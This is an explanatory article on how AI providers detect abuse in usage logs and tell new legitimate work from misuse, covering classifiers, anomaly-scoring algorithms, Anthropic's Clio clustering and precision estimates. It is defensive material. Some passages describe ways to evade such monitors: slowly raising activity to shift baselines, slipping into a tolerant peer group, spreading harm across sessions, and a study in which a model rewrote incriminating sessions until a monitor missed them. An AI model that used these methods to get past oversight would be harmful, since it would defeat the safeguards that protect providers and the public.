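# Telling New Legitimate Uses from Abuse When Monitoring AI Usage for Anomalies

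## What unusual use can and cannot show

Anomaly monitoring searches an AI company's customer records for activity unlike the rest. A small share of customers use large language models to write malware, run frauds or plan more serious harm. Providers have tools to detect known kinds of abuse, and they hope that new kinds, which those tools will miss, will at least look unusual. But legitimate work can look unusual too, such as when a security researcher tries a new technique or a laboratory takes on a project no one has attempted before.

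### What a provider records

A usage log is a provider's record of prompts (what the user typed or uploaded), outputs (what the model returned), tool calls (an agent's actions, such as running a program or querying a database), times, and payment and connection data. Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collected consumer users' names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details, inputs and outputs, device types, time zones, dates and times of access, and IP addresses, which indicate rough location. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, keeps "abuse monitoring logs" on businesses that connect their own software to its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated content checks. By default, OpenAI deletes them within 30 days, unless the law or a risk of harm calls for keeping them longer.

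An analyst who opens an alert may be able to read the whole conversation or may see little more than a label, depending on what data the provider keeps. Approved business customers can keep their prompts and responses out of OpenAI's logs, which is known as zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews the Private Safety Processing system it has built for these customers. Software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions, in storage the customer controls or holds the keys to, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of whatever it finds. Anthropic instead required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, on the ground that sophisticated attacks span many requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected customers to dislike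 the rule, and it has since said it will soften it for businesses that hold the data themselves.

### Matching known abuse and looking for the unfamiliar

Matching starts from a description of something already known to be bad. The strictest version compares hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company hashes uploaded images and checks them against databases of known child sexual abuse material. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples to recognise a defined category of content, matches more loosely, so it can catch an old kind of request in new wording. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, some specially trained and some given only written instructions, and runs several at once, one for each type of harm.

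Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, also scores each customer's pattern of use. The score depends on factors such as how often the classifiers find harmful content, how severe it is, and whether the customer keeps trying to get around the model's safeguards. This covers much more than a single message, but it still relies on predefined categories, and a harm outside them would add little to the score.

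Unsupervised detection needs no examples labelled as abuse or legitimate. Software measures features of each conversation or account and picks out those that differ markedly from the ones it compares them with. Such a conversation, account or group of accounts is called an anomaly, or outlier. Whether something counts as an anomaly depends on the comparison. If a hospital suddenly sends thousands of programming requests, that is unusual for the hospital but not among customers at large. Anthropic uses some unsupervised detection. It compares spikes in an account's activity with typical use, and it groups conversations by topic to see what topics appear. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* reported that the grouping has found malicious uses that the company's searches for known abuse had missed. That is a good reason to look for unfamiliar use, but the claim is Anthropic's own,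 and it doesn't include how many harmless groups its analysts had to read to find the malicious ones.

### Whether use is new and whether it is harmful

Abuse here means use that breaks the provider's rules or causes serious harm. Rule-breaking and harm usually occur together, but a customer can break the terms by sharing an account with a colleague and hurt nobody, and someone can do damage in a way the provider didn't foresee when writing the rules. Legitimate novelty means permitted, useful activity that is new or rare in the logs. Novelty and harm vary independently, which gives four combinations. The examples are invented.

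| | Legitimate | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A student asks why a homework program will not run | A fraudster orders hundreds of emails that imitate a bank |
| **New** | A laboratory sets agents to collect virus sequences overnight for a diagnostic test | An extortionist sets agents to read stolen files and price a ransom for each victim |

An anomaly detector sorts activity into the rows of this table, but the provider wants it sorted into the columns. The fraudster may well escape an anomaly detector, because thousands of other accounts have written fake bank emails and one more doesn't stand out. A log without anomalies can therefore still be full of abuse. Catching that fraudster is a job for a classifier. The laboratory and the extortionist, meanwhile, may both come out at the top of the list, because both run many sessions with little human typing and work with material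 that few other customers touch. An analyst can't tell which is which from how far each lies from ordinary use.

### Denning's assumption, and the objection to it

The idea that searching for unusual activity will turn up misuse is much older than AI services. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning hypothesized that exploiting a computer system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns in its audit records (the logs of logins, commands and file accesses) can reveal a break-in. Her model keeps a statistical profile of how users normally use programs and files, and reports an anomaly when new records differ too much from that profile. For example, guessing passwords produces a burst of failed logins, while someone with a stolen password may log in from an unusual place at an unusual hour and then browse through directories instead of editing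 documents as the account's owner would.

This reasoning works well for stolen AI accounts. The owner's past use is available for comparison, and a thief who wants to use as much of the service as possible before anyone notices has little reason to imitate it. The reasoning works less well for a customer who opened the account to abuse it, because there is no history of legitimate use to compare against.

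There is also a more important logical gap. Denning's hypothesis is that misuse is abnormal, but an operator who receives an alert needs the converse to hold, that abnormal use is misuse, or at least is misuse often enough to justify an analyst's time. The converse does not follow from the hypothesis. Denning knew this, and left open whether anyone could distinguish anomalies caused by intrusions from those with other causes.

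In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why network operators hardly used anomaly detectors, even though researchers had published a great many. Part of their explanation was that machine learning is best at finding more of what it has already seen. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector typically learns only what is normal and treats everything else as suspect. This works if its picture of normal is complete (the "closed world" of the title), but real network traffic varies far too much for that.

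The other part was about meaning. A detector finds a deviation, but the operator needs to know what happened and whether it matters, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. Whether a deviation matters often depends on local policy. A company may forbid file-sharing software that a university allows, and traffic statistics don't show which policy applies. Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for anomaly detection. They advised aiming it at a narrow, specific threat, and understanding why the chosen features should bear on that threat before trusting a score built from them.

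An AI usage log is in one respect much easier to interpret than network traffic, because most of it is readable language. If the provider has kept the content, an analyst who gets an alert about a burst of requests can read them and see at once, for example, that an account has been asking about viral enzymes. But the text may not show whether the people behind the account have a good reason to ask.

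### Why new abilities keep producing legitimate novelty

A record of normal use describes what customers did with past models. When a model gains an ability, people start using it for work they could not do before, and the log contains no earlier examples to compare that work with. Most of the clear examples come from science. Early users of Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for scientists, used it for work such as designing CRISPR screens (experiments that switch off many genes to see what each does) and predicting protein structures. Users can connect their own datasets and software to it, so two laboratories with the same aim may produce quite different sequences of tool calls. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, models designed proteins against a set of 15 targets with minimal human involvement, and more than a fifth of the designs succeeded. Protein designers elsewhere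 will want to use models this way too.

Some of this work involves subjects that worry safety teams. Anthropic has described a research team that had several companies' agents retrieve sequences from NCBI Virus, a database virologists use for surveillance and to develop diagnostic tests. The agents were not accurate enough until the team gave them a dedicated retrieval tool, after which accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In a log, this improvement would look like an account starting to retrieve viral genomes efficiently through a tool few others use.

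The search that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is a larger example. Claude had a single brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search took 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents added further tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. One report described an unknown enzyme system beside a run of repeating DNA, which an agent came across while reading raw sequence during a side investigation.

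Nearly everything about this search would stand out next to an ordinary account's activity. It used about ten million tokens an hour for most of a day, and sessions started more sessions with nobody at the keyboard. Its subject was viral DNA. The viruses infect bacteria, which makes the work much less alarming, but a crude topic label such as "virus genetics" would omit that detail. The search was a project of Anthropic, the provider itself. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the research group behind it, which the company had formed that spring. The example therefore illustrates what such activity looks like, but it is not evidence that a false alarm occurred. If an outside laboratory had run the same job, Anthropic would have needed some way to find out who they were and what they were trying to do.

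A new legitimate use looks less unusual as more people adopt it. Once a few hundred laboratories run such searches, the next one to do so no longer stands out in the logs. Just after a release, though, honest early users and abusers with new methods arrive together, and there is no precedent for either. Being unusual is therefore the weakest evidence of abuse when a provider most wants warning of unknown kinds.

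### The same words from an attacker and a defender

Harmful requests often read the same as harmless ones, so reading the content does not always settle an alert. Computer security is largely dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or work can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. OpenAI has pointed out that defence and attack often rely on the same underlying knowledge. It gave the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" when announcing a pilot of trusted access, which gives wider permissions to users whose identity, institution or purpose the provider has checked. A programmer might send that request the week before a product ships. A thief could send the same request with code copied from the target, since only the word "my" indicates who owns the code.

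Defenders need help with more kinds of work than outsiders tend to expect. OpenAI counts malware analysis among the legitimate defensive uses of its model GPT-5.5. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, may also have to prove in a controlled environment that a flaw is exploitable. The most convincing proof is a working attack, which an intruder could also use.

Looking across several conversations helps somewhat. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to Axios and other reporters a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Neither conversation is worrying on its own, but together they suggest a planned break-in. In a report covered by Gizmodo, OpenAI said more generally that it concentrates on patterns of behaviour by threat actors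 rather than on isolated exchanges. But Houze's sequence would also fit a penetration tester's ordinary work, and OpenAI warns that bad actors disguise threats as routine research and coordinate across accounts. The tester, unlike an intruder, has a contract with the system's owner, but the log doesn't include that contract.

Content can still help distinguish legitimate use from abuse. A reviewer can identify an image that matches a known abuse file without knowing why the user sent it, and some users state their purpose outright. The many cases between these are harder to judge, because the request is technical and the stated purpose is plausible but unchecked.

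### Right and wrong alerts

An alert is a case that the system flags. Triage is deciding which alerts to examine, in what order, and what to do about each. An alert is a true positive if the case is abusive and a false positive, or false alarm, if it is legitimate. Among the cases the system does not flag, the abusive ones are false negatives and the legitimate ones are true negatives.

The detection rate is the share of abusive cases that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are abusive. People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. A system can flag a very small share of legitimate cases, yet most of the cases it flags can still be legitimate if the base rate (the share of all accounts or conversations that are abusive) is low enough.

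An anomaly detector can correctly identify unusual activity and still raise a false positive for abuse. Suppose it flags the laboratory that ran the overnight virus search. The activity was unlike anything else in the log, so the detector worked as designed, but the laboratory did nothing wrong. A team that counts such alerts as correct because the activity was unusual may report high precision, but that figure measures how well the detector finds novelty, not how well it finds abuse.

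## How to score AI use as unusual

An anomaly detector gives every case a score, and analysts start with the highest. In *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand (2002) called this a suspicion score and warned that statistics alone can seldom establish fraud, so a high score is a reason to look more closely. The score depends on four choices: what to treat as one case, what to measure about it, what to compare it with, and which algorithm to use for the comparison. The first three often affect who gets flagged more than the algorithm does.

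### What to treat as one case

A provider can score each message as it arrives, but a single message carries little information. A session (one conversation or one run of an agent) carries more, an account carries more than a session, and a set of accounts that seem to belong to the same people carries the most.

Fraud investigators have long known that transactions that look harmless individually can be suspicious together. In Bolton and Hand's example, American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so money launderers split large sums into smaller deposits. A string of deposits just under the limit is suspicious even if any one of them is not. Investigators can therefore look for patterns in a transaction, an account, a business or a ring of businesses, and sometimes at several levels at once.

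A provider can lose much of the evidence of abuse by judging sessions separately. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) simulated misuse in which one user spread a harmful project over many sessions. Its 336 test scenarios included ordinary ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. A language model that judged each session alone caught only 44.6% of the attacks, because most sessions did not contain enough to flag. When it did flag something, it was right 96.2% of the time, though the test set contained far more abuse than real traffic does. A detector that pooled what each user had obtained across sessions caught 75.0% of the attacks.

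The second detector checked the model's outputs against expert-written lists of the components of known kinds of attack, so it was not an anomaly detector. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that it would miss an attack nobody had listed. The result supports scoring accounts as well as sessions, but it doesn't show how well unsupervised detection would do with the same pooled material.

In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a model that read one session at a time caught all 26 attacks when each left visible evidence in at least one session. A second model then rewrote the incriminating sessions, up to six times each, using the first model's criticisms. The detection rate fell to about 54%. A detector that read the full log did no better, at 50%, but one that kept only a small selection of earlier messages reached 73%. So a larger unit helps only if the detector can find the relevant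 parts of it. The detection rate would probably fall less in practice, because real abusers don't see the detector's criticisms.

Larger units also have drawbacks. A software company's account may carry requests from thousands of its own customers, and one abuser among them will hardly change the account's averages. Linking separate accounts can cause false alarms. Isak and Dressman suggest linking them by payment details, device fingerprints and IP addresses, since an abuser can open new accounts more easily than replace all of these. But everyone at a university may share a few IP addresses, and one grant may pay for all of a laboratory's accounts, so software that treats every shared address or card as a sign of coordination will wrongly flag many colleagues.

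### What to measure

Features are the measurements that describe each case. The feature for a text's meaning is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then compare two texts by measuring the distance between their lists. Embeddings capture a request's subject matter well, but not its purpose.

Timing and volume features include tokens per hour, when an account is active, and the gaps between requests. Tool features record which programs an agent called, how often and in what order. Payment and connection features might include the account's age, how many other accounts use the same card, and whether the customer connects through a VPN, a service that hides the user's location. If a business customer has zero data retention, an outside analyst may have only these kinds of features. The analyst can use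 them to tell that a laboratory has automated its work, but not what the work is.

A feature can also describe how normal something is for a particular user. The security company CrowdStrike does this to find people misusing its own platform, for example by logging in with a stolen account and switching off a customer's defences. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, estimate the probability of each browser attribute for each user:

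P(attribute = x | user u) = (N(x, u) + α) / (N(u) + β)

Here N(x, u) is the number of the user's past events with that attribute, and N(u) is the user's total number of past events. The constant β is 1, and α is a small number that keeps the value for a first occurrence above zero. A user with 200 past events, all in Chrome, gets a value of about 0.995 for Chrome and almost zero the first time they open Firefox. The switch to Firefox could mean an intruder or just a new laptop. Drew and colleagues give the similar example of a rare corporate VPN that raises the anomaly score although it is harmless.

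Features overlap, which can make a case look stranger than it is. The laboratory that ran a virus search overnight would have high token use, odd hours, many tool calls and hardly any typing. All four follow from one fact, that the laboratory automated the job, and a detector that simply adds them up counts that fact four times. A standard remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, applied to card accounts:

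d = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ))

The account's features are y, and the comparison group's averages are μ. The matrix C shows how much each feature varies in the group and which features rise and fall together. Using its inverse puts tokens and hours on a common scale and gives less weight to a feature that mostly repeats another.

### Whom to compare with

The reference group is the set of users, or the past activity, that an account is compared with. In an invented example, the average distance between embeddings of an account's work and those of its ten nearest neighbours is 0.8. The median for all users is 0.2, so this account is 4 times as far from its neighbours as a typical user. Among molecular biologists, whose projects have less in common with one another, the median is 0.7, and the ratio is only about 1.1. If the provider flags every ratio above 3, it will flag the account when comparing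 it with all users but not when comparing it with molecular biologists, even though the account's activity is the same.

With the first comparison, the provider would also flag the median molecular biologist, whose ratio of 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5, is above the threshold. That means flagging more than half of all molecular biologists for work that is normal in their field.

Comparing biologists with biologists solves that problem but gives abusers a way to avoid detection. Someone who wants help making a pathogen more dangerous may also be 0.8 away from the nearest accounts. If that person gets into the biologists' group, the ratio is 1.1 and no alert appears. An abuser with biological aims would most like to join this group because it tolerates the widest range of biology. Joining may be easy when software assigns groups by topic, since a few weeks of routine questions about cloning genes would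 be enough.

A provider can make this harder by basing membership on something other than the conversations, such as a verified institutional affiliation. But then an independent scientist with no institution stays in the general group and keeps setting off alerts. The provider can also keep both ratios. An account that is ordinary for biologists but very different from everyone else may not be worth an analyst's time, but its requests could still get a quick automated check.

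### Similar accounts and an account's own past

Bolton and Hand introduced peer-group analysis in 2001 to compare an account systematically with similar ones. Weston and colleagues' version for payment cards divides each account's history into periods and summarises each period by the average amount spent, the number of transactions, and how widely the spending was spread over types of merchant. The accounts whose histories most closely match an account's own become its peer group, which had 100 active members in their experiment. Every night the software summarises the last seven days for the account and its peers, and flags the account if the Mahalanobis distance between it and the peers' average exceeds a threshold.

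Comparing an account with its peers allows for changes in normal behaviour. Most cardholders spend more in December, so an account that does the same stays close to its peers. AI use changes in a similar way after a model release. If fifty genomics laboratories start running agents overnight because a new model can handle it, each laboratory's use still resembles that of the others.

Fraudulent accounts in a peer group may widen the group's spread so much that another fraud looks normal, or shift its average so far that an honest account looks unusual. Weston and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each account with only the 75% of its peers that had stayed closest to their own peer groups. They also warned that the method will not work for every account, since some have no others that follow them closely, and proposed measuring how well a peer group has tracked its account in the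 past.

That measure would be valuable for AI monitoring. A scientist with a unique project has no good peers, so a large distance from the nearest substitutes means very little. A provider could mark such an account as having no reliable comparison instead of putting it at the top of the alert list. The account would still need another kind of check, since an abuser with an original method may also have no good peers.

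Break-point analysis, from the same 2001 work by Bolton and Hand, compares an account with its own past. Software keeps a moving window of the account's activity and checks for a break, which is a sudden difference in size or frequency between the newest events and the older ones. On an AI service, a break might be a jump in tokens per hour, or a switch to network scanning by an account that had only written marketing copy. In a later review, Bolton and Hand credit Goldberg and Senator with "break detection" in 1997.

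The two methods react differently to the same events:

| Account | Compared with its own past | Compared with similar accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen by someone who uses it heavily | Sharp break | Unusual |
| Laboratory adopting a new method along with its field | Sharp break | Ordinary |
| Laboratory trying a method before anyone else | Sharp break | Unusual |
| Abuser since the day it opened | No earlier honest use to compare | Unusual, unless it imitates the group |

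Using both methods clears a laboratory whose AI use changes along with the rest of its field, but a laboratory that changes before the others gets the same two results as a stolen account.

The baseline also needs updating, because honest users change their habits. An abuser can exploit these updates by increasing activity slowly, so that each week's use becomes part of the next week's normal. Bolton and Hand mention a suggestion from work on telephone fraud to leave very suspicious activity out of the update. But if the laboratory's legitimate new project scores high on the first night, this rule keeps it out of the baseline. It would then score high every night after that, so someone has to be able to mark the project as cleared.

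### Four algorithms and what they miss

**Nearest-neighbour distance**, the score used in the biologist example, is the average distance from a case to its k closest neighbours. It is easy to explain, and an analyst can read the neighbouring cases to check the comparison. However, it ignores how spread out each kind of use normally is. If programmers typically lie 0.1 from their neighbours, a programmer at 0.4 is doing something quite odd, yet scores lower than an ordinary biologist at 0.7. The method also misses groups of accounts running the same scheme. If there are twenty such accounts and k is ten, each has ten close neighbours and a score near zero.

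**Local outlier factor** corrects the ruler. It compares how crowded the space is around a case with how crowded it is around that case's neighbours. The calculation has three steps:

1. For a case a and each of its k nearest neighbours b, take the larger of two distances: the distance from a to b, and the distance from b to its own k-th nearest neighbour. This is the reachability distance, and it stops very small gaps from distorting the result.
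2. Average these distances over the neighbours and divide 1 by the average, which gives the local density of a.
3. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of a.

A result near 1 means the case is about as isolated as its neighbours. The programmer, who is 0.4 from neighbours that are 0.1 apart, scores roughly 4, and the biologist, who is 0.8 from neighbours that are 0.7 apart, scores roughly 1.1. In effect, the algorithm builds a reference group for each case without anyone labelling the biologists. But an abuser whose usage resembles the biologists' also scores 1.1, and the algorithm still misses a scheme with more than k similar accounts.

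**Isolation forest** takes a different approach, based on how easily random cuts separate a case from the rest. The algorithm draws a sample of n cases, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting the parts until each case stands alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth, then builds many more trees in the same way. An unusual case tends to end up alone after few splits. The score is

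s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

where h(x) is the number of splits needed to isolate case x in one tree (with an adjustment where the tree stopped early), E[h(x)] is the average over all the trees, and c(n) is the average expected for a sample of n cases. For 256 cases, c(n) is about 10.2. A case that takes 10.2 splits on average scores 0.5, one that takes only 4 scores about 0.76, and one that takes 14 scores about 0.39.

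Isolation forests are fast and handle a mixture of counts, times and yes-or-no features well. They are less good at finding a case that is unusual only compared with its near neighbours, like the programmer at 0.4, because the early cuts split the whole population. They also work poorly on raw embeddings, because each cut uses a single number, and one number in an embedding rarely means much.

The operator often has to set in advance the share of cases that an isolation forest will mark as anomalies, which Drew and colleagues call the contamination ratio. With a ratio of 0.05, the forest will mark about 5% of cases even in a week with no abuse, so the number of alerts doesn't measure how much abuse there is.

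**Reconstruction error** usually comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. After training on past activity, the network rebuilds familiar records well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the record x and the rebuilt version x̂, written ‖x − x̂‖². If the training data contained many fake bank emails, the network will have learned to rebuild those too, so they will score low. A powerful network may also rebuild some new kinds of abuse well enough that they score low. Complicated legitimate work, such as a long agent run with dozens of tools, can score high because there is more to rebuild.

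None of the four algorithms uses information about harm, so switching between them changes only which unusual cases rank highest.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic is called Clio. It looks for patterns shared by many conversations, where an outlier detector looks for cases that stand apart. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, the tool works in five steps:

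1. **Facets.** A model reads each conversation and notes attributes such as its topic, the task the user set and the language. Ordinary code counts simple things such as the number of turns.
2. **Embeddings.** Software turns one of these written summaries into an embedding. The choice of summary decides what counts as similar. A summary of the topic brings together conversations about the same subject, while a summary of the user's prompting style brings together people who write to the model in the same way.
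3. **Clusters.** An algorithm called k-means places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats. The number of clusters can run to many thousands.
4. **Descriptions.** A model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. **Hierarchy.** A model helps to sort the clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen and work down to the details.

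The analyst explores the result as a map or a tree and can colour it by another facet, such as language. In 2024, the estimated cost was $49 per 100,000 conversations, which made frequent runs practical.

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, with known topics in 20 broad categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 synthetic chats about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84% across 18 categories. The team attributed the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to lower-quality chats, because the model that wrote them was evasive about harmful subjects. These figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations by subject, not how much abuse it detects, and an analyst might still overlook a correctly sorted cluster.

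Clio has different privacy rules for research and for safety work. In a research run, the model leaves private details out of its summaries, the software discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes clusters that still contain private information. Safety runs skip the last two steps because a minimum number of accounts, while it protects individuals, would also delete a cluster made by two or three people running a scheme. In safety runs, a small number of authorised staff can also trace the results to individual accounts.

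### Abuse that is too similar

Clio's best-known success involved accounts that were not outliers. It found a large cluster of conversations, from many accounts, that all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, which also broke the rules on content. Clio also led staff to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of these schemes used formats that a simple search for matching text would have missed.

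A nearest-neighbour score would have rated the spam accounts as very ordinary, because each had plenty of others close by. The accounts looked suspicious because supposedly unrelated people were asking for nearly the same thing. A provider that equates distance with danger can miss coordinated abuse, which can form a dense cluster, and wrongly flag a scientist working alone on something new, who is an outlier.

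Searching for dense clusters also produces false alarms. Two hundred students with the same assignment will send very similar requests on the same evening, and so will people following a popular tutorial. Anthropic does not act automatically on Clio's clusters, partly because some accounts in a bad cluster may have done nothing wrong.

Clio is not much use for finding a lone abuser either. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, even if it fits poorly, and the cluster's title describes what most of its members have in common. One alarming conversation among a hundred routine ones can therefore go unnoticed under a routine title. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, including a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

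Clustering is better suited to new uses that many people take up together. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer desktop in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of the conversations that used this feature. These would have been a small and strange minority among all conversations, but when analyzed separately they formed their own clusters, which let the safety team see what people were using the feature for. The team took action against some accounts and refined its safeguards. It has also used Clio to check its classifiers.

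### Error rates in recent tests

Researchers have published many papers on finding anomalies in logs with language models, but most study software runtime logs, which record a program's events and failures, rather than logs of AI use. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on runtime logs. Detecting anomalies and converting raw messages into a standard form made up about two thirds of that work. Success at detecting failing servers does not show that a method can detect dishonest customers, who can change their behaviour to avoid notice.

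Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, studied a problem closer to abuse. They created 75 normal and suspicious login scenarios on a test network and compared a statistical anomaly detector with three language models. The statistical detector, which is related to the isolation forest and looks for departures from past behaviour, missed 74.5% of the anomalies. The best language model, Llama 3.1 8B, missed 11.8%. On 20 borderline cases with weaker signs, Llama caught 80% and the statistical detector caught 15%.

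The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because its instructions described each scenario and listed seven behavioural cues to consider. The model also raised more false alarms. The published rates imply that there were 24 normal scenarios, of which the model flagged two and the statistical detector none. With so few scenarios, the true rate could be much higher or lower, but at anything like two in 24, a service with millions of users would generate more alerts than any team could read. Still, reading a description of the behaviour clearly helped, and an AI provider has more to read than the operator of a login server.

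CrowdStrike's results come from a working system. On past data, its isolation forest had to flag about 20% of events to catch every known case of abuse. Flagging 2.5% caught about 40% of the cases. Drew and colleagues therefore used the forest as a first filter and added rankings from the company's investigators, who rated risk factors from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad". For instance, they rated creating a new user as slightly bad and a suspicious VPN as very bad. The final score combines these rankings with the anomaly score, so a case reaches the top only if it is both unusual and worrying.

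The combined system caught 39% of 28 known cases, compared with 4% for CrowdStrike's existing rules. This test favors the system, because the team had tuned its weights on the same data. A five-month live trial provides better evidence. Investigators reviewed 173 of the system's alerts and found 23 cases of real abuse and 150 false alarms, a precision of 13.3%. They also reviewed 1,925 alerts from the existing rules and found 71 cases, a precision of 3.7%. Of the system's 23 cases, 19 had not appeared among the rules' high-priority alerts, so the company would probably have missed them without the system.

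## How to estimate how many alerts will be wrong

CrowdStrike needed a five-month trial to learn that about 13% of its new system's alerts were right. But a provider usually wants an estimate before it decides whether to switch a detector on and how many analysts to hire. It can easily calculate one from the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate, but with new kinds of abuse it often has to guess at least one of these.

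### From error rates to precision

In an invented example, a service has 10 million accounts, and 1,000 of them are abusive. Its detector flags 90% of the abusive accounts and 1% of the 9,999,000 legitimate ones. That gives 900 correct alerts and 99,990 false ones, so the precision, or the share of all 100,890 alerts that are correct, is about 0.9%.

Bayes' rule gives the answer for any set of rates:

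precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all accounts that are abusive and flagged. The bottom adds the share that are legitimate and flagged.

Most people guess a far higher precision because they forget how many legitimate accounts the 1% applies to. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

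The same calculation is easier to follow with odds. Before any test, the odds that an account is abusive are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies the odds by d / f, which is 90, so they become 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. The alert is strong evidence, but abuse is still unlikely because it was so rare to begin with. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, warns that analysts often see a large ratio, such as the 90 here, and conclude that the flagged person is probably guilty, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

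For half the alerts to be right, false alerts would have to fall to 900. The false positive rate would then be 900 / 9,999,000, or about 0.009%, which is about 1/111 of the detector's rate. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 1,000 abusive accounts and still flagged 1% of legitimate ones would have a precision of just under 1%.

The simplest way to reduce false alerts is to raise the score needed to trigger an alert, but that also misses real cases, as CrowdStrike found with its first filter. If a stricter setting in the example caught 400 abusive accounts instead of 900, the false positive rate would have to fall further, to 0.004%, for half the alerts to be right.

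Overall accuracy, the share of all accounts that a detector labels correctly, doesn't help estimate how many alerts will be wrong. The detector in the example is 99.0% accurate, but one that never flagged anybody would be 99.99% accurate.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users that produced a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belonged to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion needed a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70%, which he thought more realistic, reduced the share of real alarms only to 58%. But with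 a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms were real, even with perfect detection.

Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so his network had 100,000 events a day, and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 meant one false alarm a day. A security officer could easily investigate that, but he thought an officer who kept finding nothing would soon ignore every alarm, including the real ones. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

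That standard may be too strict for an AI provider. Axelsson's officer had other duties, but a provider can employ analysts who spend all day on alerts and expect most of them to be wrong. The lowest precision that is still worth their time depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Axelsson also compared his requirement with the few test results published by then. Some detectors that matched known attacks came close to what he required, but all the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. For the systems that fell short, he estimated that between 1 alarm in 10 and 1 in 1,000 would be real. CrowdStrike's 13%, from a quarter of a century later, is at the better end of that range, though the two figures come from very different settings.

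He admitted that his base rate was subjective. His argument also depends on what counts as a case, and he conceded that an intruder using someone else's identity might leave traces in many more than ten records. The choice of what to count matters just as much for AI logs. Suppose a provider checks each session separately, with a false positive rate of 1%, and a typical customer has 50 sessions a month. If the errors were independent, about 40% of legitimate customers would set off at least one false alert each month. In practice, one customer's sessions resemble each other, so fewer customers would be affected, but some would be flagged repeatedly. A false positive rate is hard to interpret unless the provider states whether it applies to messages, sessions or accounts.

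### Adding a second test

An obvious remedy is to run a second test on the alerts. Suppose it keeps 80% of the abusive accounts that the first test flagged and 2% of the legitimate ones. That leaves 720 of the 900 correct alerts and about 2,000 of the 99,990 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 26%, and analysts have about 2,700 alerts to read instead of 100,890. However, the second test misses another 180 abusive accounts, so the two tests together catch 72% of the abusive accounts.

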